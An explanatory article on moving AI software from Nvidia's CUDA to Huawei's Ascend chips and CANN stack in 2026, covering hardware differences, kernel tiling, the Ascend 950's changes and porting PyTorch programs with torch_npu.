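# Software migration from Nvidia CUDA to Huawei Ascend in China, 2026

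## CUDA, Ascend and the software between them

Ascend is a family of AI chips that the Chinese company Huawei designs for data centres. CUDA is the platform programmers use to write software for the chips of Huawei's American rival, Nvidia. Programs written for CUDA do not run on Ascend, and for years this was one of the main reasons Chinese AI developers kept buying from Nvidia even when Huawei had chips to sell. A firm that switched to Ascend had to replace much of its software and then maintain the replacement.

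Raw computing power explains less of this than one might expect. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts the arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B at a little over a third of that of Nvidia's H100, and its price at a little over a third as well. Slower memory, slower links between chips and short supply also counted against the 910B, and Blablová and Rahman think short supply mattered most. But developers also described Huawei's software as unstable, full of bugs and badly documented, and Huawei sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them get CUDA programs running on its chips. According to Jiang's *Tech war*, Li Guojie, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that Chinese AI chips were comparable to Nvidia's as hardware and that Nvidia's real strength was CUDA.

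In spring 2026 the obstacle seemed to be shrinking. The Financial Times, in *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*, reported that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion that year. Tom's Hardware, in *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, attributed the demand largely to DeepSeek's V4, an open model that the Chinese lab had tuned for Huawei's software instead of CUDA. The Financial Times was more guarded, reporting that rules in Washington and Beijing were keeping Nvidia out of the market and that developers found Huawei's software improving but still at a significant disadvantage. By October Shan and Patel, in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026), were calling Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed". These accounts differ partly because they were written months apart, and much of the remaining disagreement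 probably arises because "software" covers several layers and some quite different jobs.

### How CUDA became the default

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. Nvidia first sold GPUs for video games, and scientists who wanted to use one for anything else had to express their calculation as a graphics problem. CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in November 2006, made this unnecessary. Nvidia defines it as a parallel computing platform and programming model for general computing on GPUs. It includes a language close to C, a compiler, a large collection of libraries, and tools for debugging and measuring speed.

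Ian Buck, who led the work, told Computer Weekly in *CUDA at 20* that the aim was to change C as little as possible, so programmers could start from what they already knew. CUDA made no money for ten years, but Nvidia kept old programs working. Buck said code written for the first version still runs on the company's newest chips.

Nvidia promoted CUDA in universities. In November 2007 the company announced that more than 20 had adopted it, according to ADTmag's *Nvidia CUDA Helps Bring Parallel Programming to the Classroom* (2007). By August 2010 Nvidia counted more than 350 universities teaching CUDA and was donating textbooks, software licences and GPUs for their teaching laboratories (NVIDIA, 2010). About a year later the number had passed 500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CUDA is Already 5 Years Old*. Nvidia scientist David Kirk taught the CUDA course at the University of Illinois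 with Professor Wen-mei Hwu.

So when neural networks took off, the trained people and the libraries were already there. AlexNet, the network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning, had learned its task on Nvidia GPUs. The software that researchers use to build models grew up on CUDA, and many people who have never written a line of CUDA depend on it every day. By 2026 it had more than 1,000 libraries, and Nvidia, in its *2026 Highlights*, was quoting a Forbes figure of over 4 million developers. (Tom's Hardware gives "more than four million" for Huawei's platform as well, which looks like the CUDA figure in the wrong place.)

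### Ascend chips and CANN

Huawei calls an Ascend processor an NPU (neural processing unit), a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The 910B and 910C are the older generation. The 2026 generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions that use the same silicon but different memory, as Shan, Quilici and Chen explain in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (2026).

The 950PR, in mass production since March, is the cheaper version. Huawei sells it mainly for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The 950DT, planned for launch in the fourth quarter, has faster memory and is mainly for training, which means creating a model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers (the weights) against large amounts of data. On 30 November Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud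 brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

CANN, short for Compute Architecture for Neural Networks, is the Huawei software that does the job of CUDA on Ascend chips. It appeared in 2019, twelve years after CUDA's public release, and Huawei began to open its source code in August 2025. CANN has its own components that do work corresponding to CUDA's, but it does not accept CUDA programs.

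### The layers between a model and a chip

The model code is at the top. It is usually a few thousand lines of Python or less, and it describes the model as a series of mathematical steps on arrays of numbers. The framework is the library that supplies those steps and carries them out. Most developers use PyTorch, but Huawei has its own framework, MindSpore. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes MindSpore and CANN as part of a full alternative to CUDA.

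An operator is one such step as named by the framework, such as multiplying two matrices or adding two arrays. PyTorch's *Operator Registration* (2025) reports over 3,500 built-in operators, including variants. An operator is only a name and a definition of its inputs and outputs. A kernel is the program that does the arithmetic on a particular chip, and each operator needs a different kernel for each kind of chip.

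PyTorch's dispatcher routes each operator to the kernel registered for the device that holds the data. Nvidia's kernels have their own label, "CUDA". Newer chips share a reserved label, "PrivateUse1", under which Huawei's PyTorch adapter, torch_npu, registers the Ascend kernels.

Chip makers write the most common kernels and ship them as libraries. Other programmers can add their own, in CUDA C++ for Nvidia or in Ascend C, Huawei's low-level language. A compiler turns a kernel's source code into instructions for the chip. While a program runs, the runtime reserves memory, moves data and schedules the kernels. Large models do not fit on a single chip, so a communication library passes partial results between chips and adds them up.

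| Layer | On Nvidia chips | On Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | Python, with the device set to "cuda" | The same Python, with the device set to "npu" |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with torch_npu, or MindSpore |
| Operators | PyTorch's own, under the label "CUDA" | PyTorch's own, under the label "PrivateUse1" |
| Kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN and others; CUDA C++ for new ones | CANN operator library; Ascend C for new ones |
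| Compiler | nvcc | BiSheng |
| Runtime | CUDA Runtime | CANN Runtime |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |

Huawei's *Open Architecture* also lists a graph engine, which is not in the table. The engine compiles a chain of operators together, whereas PyTorch normally runs them one at a time.

### One request, from the question to the answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to shorten a letter, and the service runs an open model on Ascend chips. A serving program called an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and groups the request with others that arrive at the same time. These steps are the same on any chip.

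The model code then runs, calling one operator after another. When the inputs to a matrix multiplication are in an Ascend chip's memory, the dispatcher routes the call to torch_npu, which picks a kernel from the CANN library. The runtime places that kernel in a stream, a queue of work for the chip, and the chip executes it. On an Nvidia machine, the same line of Python would use cuBLAS and the CUDA runtime.

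In a well-tuned system the queues are more elaborate. Shan and colleagues examined a trace of V4 Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek's model, on the 950DT. V4 is a "mixture of experts", so each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The experts sit on different chips, so each mixture-of-experts layer has to send tokens out and collect the results. Huawei's engineers had written kernels that combine this traffic with the computation. They had also put independent operators on parallel streams, so that the one expert that every token uses added no extra time. Some of the planning for how to divide up the attention step ran on a small general-purpose processor inside the Ascend device, whereas on Nvidia systems it can run on the host computer. A firm that moves from CUDA cannot carry over this kind of tuning, so someone has to redo it for the new chip.

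Each pass through the model produces one token, and the process repeats for the next. This repetition is why kernels matter so much. A hypothetical model with 60 layers and 20 operators in each would need 1,200 kernel runs per token, or 600,000 for a 500-token answer.

A program can still run when a kernel is missing. PyTorch lets the maker of a new chip start with a dozen basic operators, which create, reshape and copy arrays, and run everything else on the CPU. According to PyTorch, this fallback gets things working at the expense of performance. If one operator in each of those 60 layers had no Ascend kernel, generating the 500-token answer would mean going to the CPU and back 30,000 times.

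AMD's MI355X shows how much performance a chip can lose without optimized kernels. It could run the larger V4 Pro on the day V4 was released, but Shan and colleagues measured only one or two tokens per second for each user, well below reading speed. AMD's engineers then replaced general-purpose PyTorch routines with optimized kernels, and within 26 days throughput on the same hardware had risen more than a hundredfold.

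The end user doesn't see these layers, only how fast the answer comes and perhaps what it costs. Developers whose model code keeps to standard operators have to change little more than the device name. Most of the migration work falls to those who supply the kernels and the layers beneath them.

### Serving, training and writing kernels

In April 2026 DeepSeek announced that it had worked with Huawei's 950PR for V4. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that most of the model's training had still taken place on Nvidia chips. A headline that says DeepSeek is "moving to Huawei" is therefore partly right, but mostly wrong about training. Reports on the move away from CUDA often conflate three kinds of migration that differ in difficulty.

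Serving a finished open model is usually the easiest workload to move. The design is fixed and the weights are public, so Huawei or anyone else can prepare the kernels once for every company that wants to run the model. Data pass through the network in only one direction. Engineers can check the answers against those from the same model on an Nvidia machine, and if a server fails, another can take over its requests.

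Training is harder to support at every layer of the software. After each forward pass, the software works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, so most operators need a second kernel for this backward pass. The chips, often thousands of them, have to exchange results at every step for weeks, which puts a heavy load on the communication library. A crash loses all work since the last saved copy, and a small numerical fault can ruin a run without any error message. Researchers also keep changing the model as they develop it. Pretraining, the first stage, which uses large amounts of data, takes far more chips and time than post-training, the later stages that adapt the model.

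Serving and training both depend on new kernels, which take specialists to write. When a lab invents a new form of attention, even Nvidia's chips have no fast kernel for it at first. For example, a kernel in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own inference software, was written for arrays 4,096 numbers wide, but V4 Pro uses arrays 7,168 wide. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that had caught the mismatch, and the program then produced corrupted output for more than a week without reporting an error, until Shan and colleagues supplied a fix.

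Few programmers can write kernels well for Nvidia chips, and fewer can for Ascend, so it matters who writes them and whether they share the result. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published Ascend support for a set of its kernel libraries. Uko notes in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* (2026) that these libraries still depend on CANN, so a firm that uses them avoids much of the kernel writing but still needs Huawei's compiler, runtime and drivers.

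## Why CUDA programs do not run on Ascend chips

A compiled CUDA program consists of instructions for Nvidia GPUs, and Ascend chips have a different instruction set. This difference can be handled by recompiling, as programmers do when they move C code from Intel to ARM processors, and Huawei has a compiler. The larger obstacle is that CUDA source code describes a calculation as the work of thousands of small threads, and before 2026 Ascend chips had nothing that ran threads of this kind.

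### Threads on a GPU, buffers on Ascend

To add two long arrays in CUDA, the programmer writes a short program for a single thread, which finds its own number i, reads element i of each array, adds the two and stores the sum. The GPU runs this program once for every element. It groups the threads into warps of 32, and all the threads in a warp run the same instruction at the same time on different data, a model called SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads). Reading from memory is slow, so the GPU switches to another warp when one has to wait, and it keeps recently used data in nearby caches. The programmer writes no code for the grouping, switching or caching.

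The 910B and 910C use SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction works on a whole vector. According to *NeutronSparse* (2026), the vector unit handles 128 numbers per cycle. It works on data in a small on-chip store, the Unified Buffer, and cannot read the chip's large main memory, called global memory. To add two arrays, the programmer copies a block of each into the buffer, issues the addition and copies the result out. *AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes these three stages as the basic pattern of Ascend C.

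The copy engines and compute units run at the same time, each following its own list of instructions. If the program does not make the vector unit wait, it may start adding before the data have arrived. Ascend C handles this with queues. One stage puts a finished block into a queue, and the next stage takes it out, waiting if the queue is empty.

A separate unit, the cube, handles matrix multiplication. It multiplies two 16 by 16 blocks of numbers in each cycle and has its own buffers: L1 for incoming data, L0A and L0B for the left and right inputs, and L0C for the sums. *AscendFHE* (2026) explains that on the 910B3, a version of the 910B, the cube and vector units sit on different cores with separate instruction streams. They exchange data through global memory, and the software has to synchronise them. The matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs, called tensor cores, instead share a processor and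 its on-chip memory with the ordinary threads.

A compiler that turns thread code into Ascend code therefore has to work out which elements can be moved together. *From Threads to Tiles*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, shows why this is hard. An instruction on such a chip can load a whole two-dimensional block, but the length of each row and the distance between rows must be multiples of 32 bytes. CUDA has no such rule. In one of the paper's examples, a small neural-network kernel, neighbouring threads in one direction read numbers that lie *h* places apart. Because *h* is known only when the program runs, that distance may not meet the 32-byte rule. In another direction the distance is 16*h* four-byte numbers, which is always a multiple of 64 bytes, and the compiler has to find this direction by itself. Branches are also difficult, because if only some threads take a branch, the vector version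 has to calculate it for all of them and mask out the unneeded results.

### One operator, two programs

The Huawei paper *CANNBOT-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of an Ascend operator, a tiling program that runs on the host computer and a kernel that runs on the chip. The tiling program uses each array's shape to determine how to cut the array into blocks and share them among the cores. The kernel moves the blocks and does the arithmetic.

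Like Ascend programs, CUDA programs have a host part, which at least sets the number of threads, and fast GPU kernels also use tiles. But a poor choice of tile hurts performance more on Ascend, because the programmer manages the buffers inside each core and has no hardware cache there to rely on.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs*, measured how much the host's decision about dividing work among the cores can affect speed. They multiplied a 3 × 87,087 matrix by an 87,087 × 256 matrix. Huawei's library divides only the output among the cores, and this output was so small that the library used one of the 24 cores and took 1,399 microseconds. Their program divided the long inner dimension instead and took 64 microseconds.

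With a more regular pair of matrices, new tile sizes alone cut the time only from 3,246 microseconds to 3,055. Rearranging one matrix in memory so that its rows started on 512-byte boundaries brought it down to 1,789, and fetching the next block while the cube was still processing the current one brought it to 1,102. For this last step, the tiling program has to leave space in L1 for an extra block, and the kernel has to fetch that block at the right moment.

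### Multiplying two matrices

Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, each number 16 bits long. Each matrix takes 2 MiB (a MiB is 1,024 KiB, and a KiB is 1,024 bytes). To calculate each number in the product, the chip multiplies a row of the left matrix by a column of the right, pair by pair, and adds up the 1,024 results. If it fetched the row and column afresh for each of the roughly one million outputs, it would read 4 GiB. Tiling avoids most of this reading by calculating a block of outputs together, so that each number fetched is used for many of them.

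The buffers of a cube core limit the size of the block, or tile. *AMLA* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists those in the Ascend 910: 512 KiB for L1, 64 KiB each for L0A and L0B, and 128 KiB for L0C. Each sum in L0C takes 32 bits, so a tile of 128 rows by 256 columns fills L0C exactly. Zhou and colleagues use this tile for matrices of the same size. It divides the product into 8 × 4 = 32 tiles. Each tile needs 128 rows of the left matrix (256 KiB) and 256 columns of the right (512 KiB), so the 32 tiles read 24 MiB in total. Writing the product in 16-bit form adds 2 MiB.

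Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix in m × n tiles requires reading 2MNK(1/m + 1/n) bytes. Larger tiles reduce this amount, but the sums for each tile must fit in on-chip memory.

| Output tile | Space for the sums | Tiles | Read | Written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 64 KiB | 64 | 32 MiB | 2 MiB |
| 128 × 256 | 128 KiB | 32 | 24 MiB | 2 MiB |
| 256 × 256 | 256 KiB (too big for L0C) | 16 | 16 MiB | 18 MiB |

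The inputs for one 128 × 256 tile take up 768 KiB, too much for L1, so the kernel loads them in slices. A slice 256 numbers deep takes 192 KiB, and L1 has room for two, one in use and one being loaded. The kernel then copies pieces 64 deep from L1 to L0A and L0B, which also have room for two each. Each tile has four slices of four pieces, so it takes 16 multiplications, and the whole product takes 512. With 256 × 256 tiles, the core has to write its unfinished sums to global memory after every slice, which is why the last row of the table shows so much data written.

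The number of cores matters too. In Zhou and colleagues' example, 16 cores process 32 tiles in two full rounds. But the 910B they tested has 24 cores, so the second round has only 8 tiles and leaves 16 cores idle. Tiles of 128 × 128 would take three rounds of half the length, which cuts computing time by a quarter but requires reading 8 MiB more. This may or may not be faster overall. At the 910B's rated speeds, reading 24 MiB from global memory takes about 16 microseconds and the arithmetic only about 6, though a shared cache outside the cores may supply much of the data faster. Zhou and colleagues wrote a performance model to choose between configurations, and its choice was the fastest for 64% of some 80,000 shapes.

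With the tile chosen, someone has to write the kernel. The steps on Ascend below follow a listing by Zhou and colleagues.

| Step | Ascend 910B | Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Share out the work | The host program calculates tile sizes and assigns tiles to cores | The programmer sets the number of threads; the GPU assigns them to processors |
| Fetch the inputs | Copy a slice from global memory to L1, then signal that it is there | Threads read what they need, or a copy engine fetches a tile |
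| Feed the matrix unit | Wait for the signal; copy pieces to L0A and L0B; signal again | Threads load pieces from shared memory or registers |
| Multiply | Wait; start the cube, which adds to the sums in L0C | Threads call the tensor cores, or multiply and add one pair at a time |
| Write the result | Wait; convert the sums to 16 bits and copy them to global memory | Each thread stores its own results |
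| Keep the units busy | Reserve a second copy of each buffer and fill it early | The GPU switches between warps; fast kernels also fetch early |

Much of the speed comes from the last row. If fetching a slice takes time *f* and multiplying it takes *c*, then L slices take L(*f* + *c*) with one buffer and *f* + (L − 1) × max(*f*, *c*) + *c* with two. For four slices, with *f* and *c* both at one microsecond, the second buffer cuts the total from eight microseconds to five.

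A beginner can write a matrix multiplication in about a dozen lines of CUDA, with one thread per output, and it will run correctly at a modest speed. On the Ascend 910B, the same beginner has to manage buffers and signals before the program works. The fastest GPU kernels are also long and difficult, and they use many of the same ideas as Ascend kernels.

Sometimes the algorithm has to change as well. In attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, matrix multiplications alternate with vector work. Liao and colleagues at Huawei studied a form used by DeepSeek, where the running result takes 256 KiB but each vector core has a buffer of only 192 KiB, which it also needs for other data. The usual GPU method would move this result back and forth through global memory to rescale it. They rearranged the calculation so that the scale factor was always a power of two. Multiplying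 a floating-point number by a power of two only changes its exponent, which the chip can do with an integer addition directly in global memory. Their kernel reached 86.8% of the chip's theoretical speed. DeepSeek's own kernel reaches 66.7% on Nvidia's H800, or 80% of that chip's throttled speed.

### Libraries, instructions, number formats and tools

Even a perfect kernel translator could not fully port many CUDA programs, because they call Nvidia's libraries for their heaviest calculations. Nvidia distributes libraries such as cuBLAS as machine code, so there is no source code to compile for another chip. Huawei has to write its own equivalent of each function, and a program cannot be ported if it needs one that Huawei has not written.

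Expert CUDA code also contains instructions that exist only on Nvidia chips, sometimes on a single generation. For example, Zhou and colleagues judge that DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's matrix library for Nvidia's Hopper chips, offers "zero portability" to Ascend. Even ordinary kernels often pass values directly between the threads of a warp, which has no literal equivalent in SIMD code.

Nvidia and Ascend chips also differ in the number formats they support. *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026) lists 4-bit and 8-bit integers and 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point numbers among the formats of the 910B's cube. The list does not include FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that recent Nvidia chips support, and Huawei's *CANN 9.0.0 Release Notes* present it as new with the 950PR. To run an FP8 model on the older chips, engineers have to convert it either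 to 16 bits, which doubles the memory for the weights, or to 8-bit integers, which requires checking its accuracy again.

The development tools also differ. Developers use Nvidia's Nsight programs to find errors and slow spots in code that runs on Nvidia GPUs. On Ascend, they use msprof to measure a kernel and cannsim to simulate one. Even an engineer with years of CUDA experience has to learn to recognize a slow Ascend kernel, such as one that leaves the cube unit idle because a copy started too late.

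### Translation, compatibility layers and rewriting

A compatibility layer can get around these obstacles by converting a finished CUDA program's instructions for another chip as the program runs. The best-known, ZLUDA, runs CUDA programs on other makers' GPUs. However, NVIDIA's *End User License Agreement* (2025) forbids users to decompile or disassemble the output of its development kit to translate it for a non-Nvidia platform. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* found that this clause was in CUDA 11.6 but not in the two previous versions. The clause was apparently aimed at ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers.

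For Ascend, the licence is probably a smaller problem than the difference in hardware. ZLUDA converts programs for one GPU into programs for another, and both GPUs have threads and warps. A similar translation layer for the 910B would have to find tiles and plan buffers from machine code while the program was running. Doing this from source code is already a research problem.

Translating from source code is legally safer. Under the licence, developers keep the rights to their own applications, so they can presumably compile their source code with someone else's compiler. They could not use Nvidia's toolkit for this, because Nvidia licenses it only for developing applications that run on systems with Nvidia GPUs.

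T2T, the compiler built by Li and colleagues, works this way for Ascend and for chips from another Chinese maker, Cambricon. It turns the threads into explicit loops, splits the program wherever threads have to wait for each other, and looks for pairs of loops that fit the two-dimensional instructions. At best, the translated benchmark kernels reached 73% of the speed of the originals on an Nvidia A100 and ran 6.9 times as fast as the output of simpler translators. Many of these kernels come from Rodinia, a general benchmark suite older than today's language models. T2T shows that automatic translation is possible, but a company that serves millions of users is unlikely to accept losing a quarter or more of its speed on its most important kernels.

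The remaining option is to rewrite the code, which avoids the licence problem and gives the best results when specialists do it. But rewriting is slow, and even Huawei's specialists have not covered every case. Zhou and colleagues tested 80,000 irregular shapes on a chip rated at 376 trillion operations per second. Huawei's hand-tuned library averaged 71.5 trillion, and the researchers' own method averaged 91 trillion. Compilers for newer kernel languages can do part of this work, and so can AI.

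### What the Ascend 950 changed

Huawei made the 950's hardware somewhat more like a GPU's, mostly by changing the vector cores and their links to the cube.

On the older chips, every vector instruction reads its inputs from the Unified Buffer and writes its result back there. If a kernel scales some numbers, adds a constant and takes an exponential, the data go through the buffer three times. The 950 adds register-based SIMD, which lets the kernel load the numbers once into registers beside the arithmetic unit, do all three operations and store the result. Huawei's *CHANGELOG* (2026) lists more than 90 new programming functions for this, and over 200 older ones that still work, so that existing Ascend operators can move to the new chip.

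The vector cores can also run up to 2,048 threads each, in warps of 32 as on Nvidia's chips, according to Pan and colleagues. The threads read global memory directly, which suits irregular tasks such as collecting scattered entries from a table. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* reports that the smallest unit of memory access has shrunk from 512 bytes to 128, so a thread that needs only a few bytes transfers less unneeded data.

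Huawei's *SIMD and SIMT Programming* gives an example that uses both styles. Threads gather numbers from scattered places, then a SIMD function adds a constant to all of them. A CUDA programmer would recognise much of the thread code, including `threadIdx`, the variable that holds a thread's number, and the triple angle brackets that launch a kernel. But the brackets take different arguments from CUDA's, and according to a comment in the code, support for `blockIdx`, another basic CUDA variable, will come later. A vector core can run only one of the two styles at a time, and the threads use at least 32 KiB of its 256 KiB buffer as a cache.

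In Huawei's new design, the cube and vector cores can exchange data without going through global memory. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x* lists a path from L0C to the Unified Buffer and paths between the Unified Buffer and L1. According to *NeutronSparse*, the first Ascend 910 had a direct path from the cube unit to the vector unit, which Huawei removed when it split them into separate cores. Restoring a direct path should help attention most, because attention constantly alternates between the two kinds of core.

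Huawei also removed some data paths, so code written for older Ascend chips needs changes too. Huawei's *Architecture Changes from 220x to 351x* explains that a kernel can no longer copy data directly from L1 to global memory. It suggests having the cube multiply the data by an identity matrix, which leaves the values unchanged but puts them in L0C, from which they can be copied to global memory.

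The matrix example is much the same on the 950. Pan and colleagues note that the 950's cube keeps the basic operations of the 910B, so the programmer still has to fill L1, L0A and L0B and empty L0C. A simple CUDA matrix multiplication, with one thread per output, could run on the vector cores, but it would leave the cube unused. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* cites Huawei's figures for the larger version of the 950PR, which are 27 trillion 32-bit operations per second on the vector cores and 486 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the whole chip. Although the precisions differ, the thread version would clearly use only a small fraction of the chip's capacity. Programmers also have to rewrite CUDA kernels that call Nvidia's tensor cores so that they use the cube.

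Still, threads make translation from source much easier, because a CUDA thread can now become an Ascend thread. In 2026 Huawei published cuda2ascend-simt, a set of rules and examples that an AI coding agent uses to port CUDA source to the 950's threads. In Huawei's tests, the agent ported 12 of 12 Nvidia sample programs and 17 of 20 PyTorch operators that large models use heavily. The other three operators depended on higher-level libraries that Ascend lacked. Huawei counted any port that worked, so some may be much slower than the originals. The tool does not support code that a program compiles while it is running, a common technique in fast CUDA libraries. Huawei only studied whether it was feasible to port DeepEP, the DeepSeek library that moves tokens between experts on different chips.

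A Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026), said in March that customers' tests of the 950PR had gone well. According to unnamed sources, technology firms were much happier with it than with the 910C because it was more compatible with CUDA and responded faster, although its raw computing power was only slightly higher. The report includes no test results or definition of "more compatible". Zuhair, in *Huawei’s Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers*, describes Huawei's new software as offering near drop-in replacements for parts of CUDA, but Huawei's own documentation suggests that this is too generous. Programmers who know CUDA will find the 950 much easier to learn than the 910C, and their simpler kernels will need only modest changes, but the fast matrix and attention kernels that large models depend on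 still have to be written for Ascend.

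## Running PyTorch programs on Ascend through CANN

Most firms that move to Ascend start with a PyTorch program that already runs on Nvidia chips. Huawei's adapter, torch_npu, lets them keep most of the code. According to the adapter's README, Ascend's *TorchNPU*, users install CANN and the chip's driver, then the standard CPU-only build of PyTorch, and finally the adapter. All the chip-specific software therefore comes from Huawei.

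### From a line of Python to the chip

This script multiplies two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, like the earlier tiling example. On an Nvidia machine, the device would be "cuda".

```python
import torch

device = "npu"
a = torch.randn(1024, 1024, device=device, dtype=torch.float16)
b = torch.randn(1024, 1024, device=device, dtype=torch.float16)
c = a @ b
print(c[0, 0].item())
```

When a script runs `import torch`, PyTorch loads any hardware adapters it finds among the installed packages. Since version 2.5.1 of torch_npu, the Ascend adapter, scripts no longer have to import it by name, though Huawei still recommends doing so. As torch_npu loads, it takes over PyTorch's PrivateUse1 label, renames it "npu" and registers its functions for memory, queues and operators.

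Newer chips have to share the PrivateUse1 label because PyTorch has little room for new labels. It stores each label as one bit in a mask, which typically limits the number to 64, according to a PyTorch blog post on hardware support. Developers needed more than 100 pull requests (proposed code changes) to turn PrivateUse1 from a placeholder into a label that works with the rest of the framework. Because chips share the label, a program cannot load two makers' adapters at once.

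The line `a @ b` calls the matrix multiplication operator. Both arrays have the "npu" label and, during training, a second label for automatic differentiation. The dispatcher handles the second label first so that PyTorch can record the step for the backward pass. It then uses the "npu" label to select Huawei's function.

That function calls CANN's operator library twice. The first call takes the shapes and number formats of the arrays and works out how much scratch memory the kernel needs. The adapter then reserves that memory, and the second call puts the kernel in a stream.

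Python goes on to the next line while the chip is still multiplying, as it would with an Nvidia GPU. Here the next line reads one number from the result, so the CPU has to wait until the chip has finished. Asynchronous execution keeps the chip busy but complicates debugging, because the error message from a failed kernel may appear several lines after the line that called it.

A program that runs on more than one chip also needs HCCL, Huawei's communication library. If two chips share the multiplication, each can take 512 columns of the left matrix and the matching 512 rows of the right. Each chip then produces a full-sized array of partial sums. The script calls PyTorch's "all-reduce" function, which HCCL carries out by adding the two arrays and leaving the total on both chips. The adapter also supports the other usual exchanges and includes a watchdog that checks for communication faults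 during a job.

Launching operators one by one takes CPU time, which matters when a model needs over a thousand operators per token. From version 2.6.0, the adapter has a graph mode, which records a sequence of operators, optimises it as a whole and can then replay it on the chip.

### The lines that change

A longer script usually has a few more references to CUDA, most of which have a direct counterpart.

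| Purpose | On Nvidia | On Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Create an array on the chip | `device="cuda"` | `device="npu"` |
| Move a model to the chip | `model.cuda()` | `model.npu()` |
| Wait for the chip to finish | `torch.cuda.synchronize()` | `torch.npu.synchronize()` |
| Use mixed precision | `torch.autocast("cuda")` | `torch.autocast("npu")` |
| Connect several chips | `init_process_group("nccl")` | `init_process_group("hccl")` |

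Huawei also supplies a module, transfer_to_npu, that makes most of these substitutions as the script runs. A cleaner solution is to write code that doesn't name the chip maker. Yu (2025), an engineer at Intel, points out in *torch.accelerator* that PyTorch's operators are already device-independent, but the functions that manage devices and streams have a separate version for each maker. Yu proposed a common set of functions for all makers. Code that uses only these needs no edits when it moves between chips, but much existing code still has "cuda" written into it.

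### Missing operators and CUDA extensions

When an operator has no Ascend kernel, PyTorch can either fall back to the CPU, as described earlier, or stop with an error. An adapter's developers can choose either behavior for each operator. An error is easy to diagnose, but a fallback can go unnoticed because the results are still correct. Besides the time spent copying data, the fallback adds a delay because the CPU has to wait for the chip to finish the queued work that produces the operator's inputs.

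Custom CUDA extensions are harder to move to Ascend. Many projects add operators written in CUDA C++, which the user's machine compiles during installation. Compilation normally fails immediately on an Ascend machine because there is no Nvidia compiler. Even if it succeeded, the extension would have registered its operators under the "CUDA" label, so the dispatcher would find no implementation for an array on an Ascend chip. Until someone writes an Ascend version, the model may not run, even if all its other operators are standard.

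Supporting packages can also cause trouble. *Installation with Ascend NPU (x86)*, a guide for ByteDance's VeOmni training framework, has separate instructions for users who want to process video or audio. They have to download the source code for version 0.5.0 of torchcodec, a PyTorch library for decoding media, and copy in a special installation script.

Programs can also become dependent on Ascend. The *PyTorch* page of Huawei's open-source documentation (昇腾开源) lists functions that exist only in the adapter, such as `fast_gelu` and `_npu_dropout`. A developer who uses them to speed up a program on Ascend has to replace them before it will run on Nvidia chips again.

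### Versions that have to match

A working installation requires compatible versions of PyTorch, torch_npu, CANN, the driver and the firmware. Version 2.12.0 of torch_npu is for PyTorch 2.12.0, and the README pairs them with CANN 9.1.0. Huawei's guide for timm, a library of image models, specifies version 2.2.0 of both PyTorch and torch_npu and requires CANN's separate kernel package. For compiling torch_npu from source, Ascend recommends gcc 10.2 on ARM machines and gcc 9.3.1 on x86.

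Version requirements can conflict when a team uses several projects together. VeOmni's *Installation with Ascend NPU (ARM)* requires version 2.10.0 of the adapter and offers ready-made system images for CANN 8.3.RC2 and 9.0.0. The guide for Triton-Ascend, which compiles kernels written in the Triton language, gives version 2.7.1 of the adapter and recommends CANN 8.5.0. A team that followed both guides exactly would need two separate environments. The Triton-Ascend guide also warns that the installer may not find the right build of PyTorch, in which case the user must first install it manually.

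Nvidia users also have version problems, but PyTorch's own releases include CUDA support. Huawei has to update its adapter, torch-npu, after each PyTorch release. It added support for PyTorch 2.10 in April 2026 and for 2.14 on 15 October, according to the package listing *torch-npu 2.14.0*. PyTorch's *Announcements* shows that version 2.15 came out 13 days later, which put the adapter behind again. Most companies can tolerate such a delay, but it matters more to researchers who want new features straight away.

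New PyTorch releases can also break features that used to work on Ascend. Most of PyTorch's unit tests cover only CPUs and CUDA, so a change can pass them all and still cause a fault on Ascend. To catch some of these faults, developers added tests that use a simulated accelerator, which runs on an ordinary CPU and uses the same PrivateUse1 label as Ascend. They also set up daily tests on real chips, including NPUs.

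### Small differences in the results

A program that runs correctly on both Nvidia and Ascend chips will not give exactly the same numbers on each. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, and adding another 1 changes nothing. Adding the two ones together first gives 16,777,218. Ascend and Nvidia kernels divide matrices into different tiles, so they add the same products in different orders.

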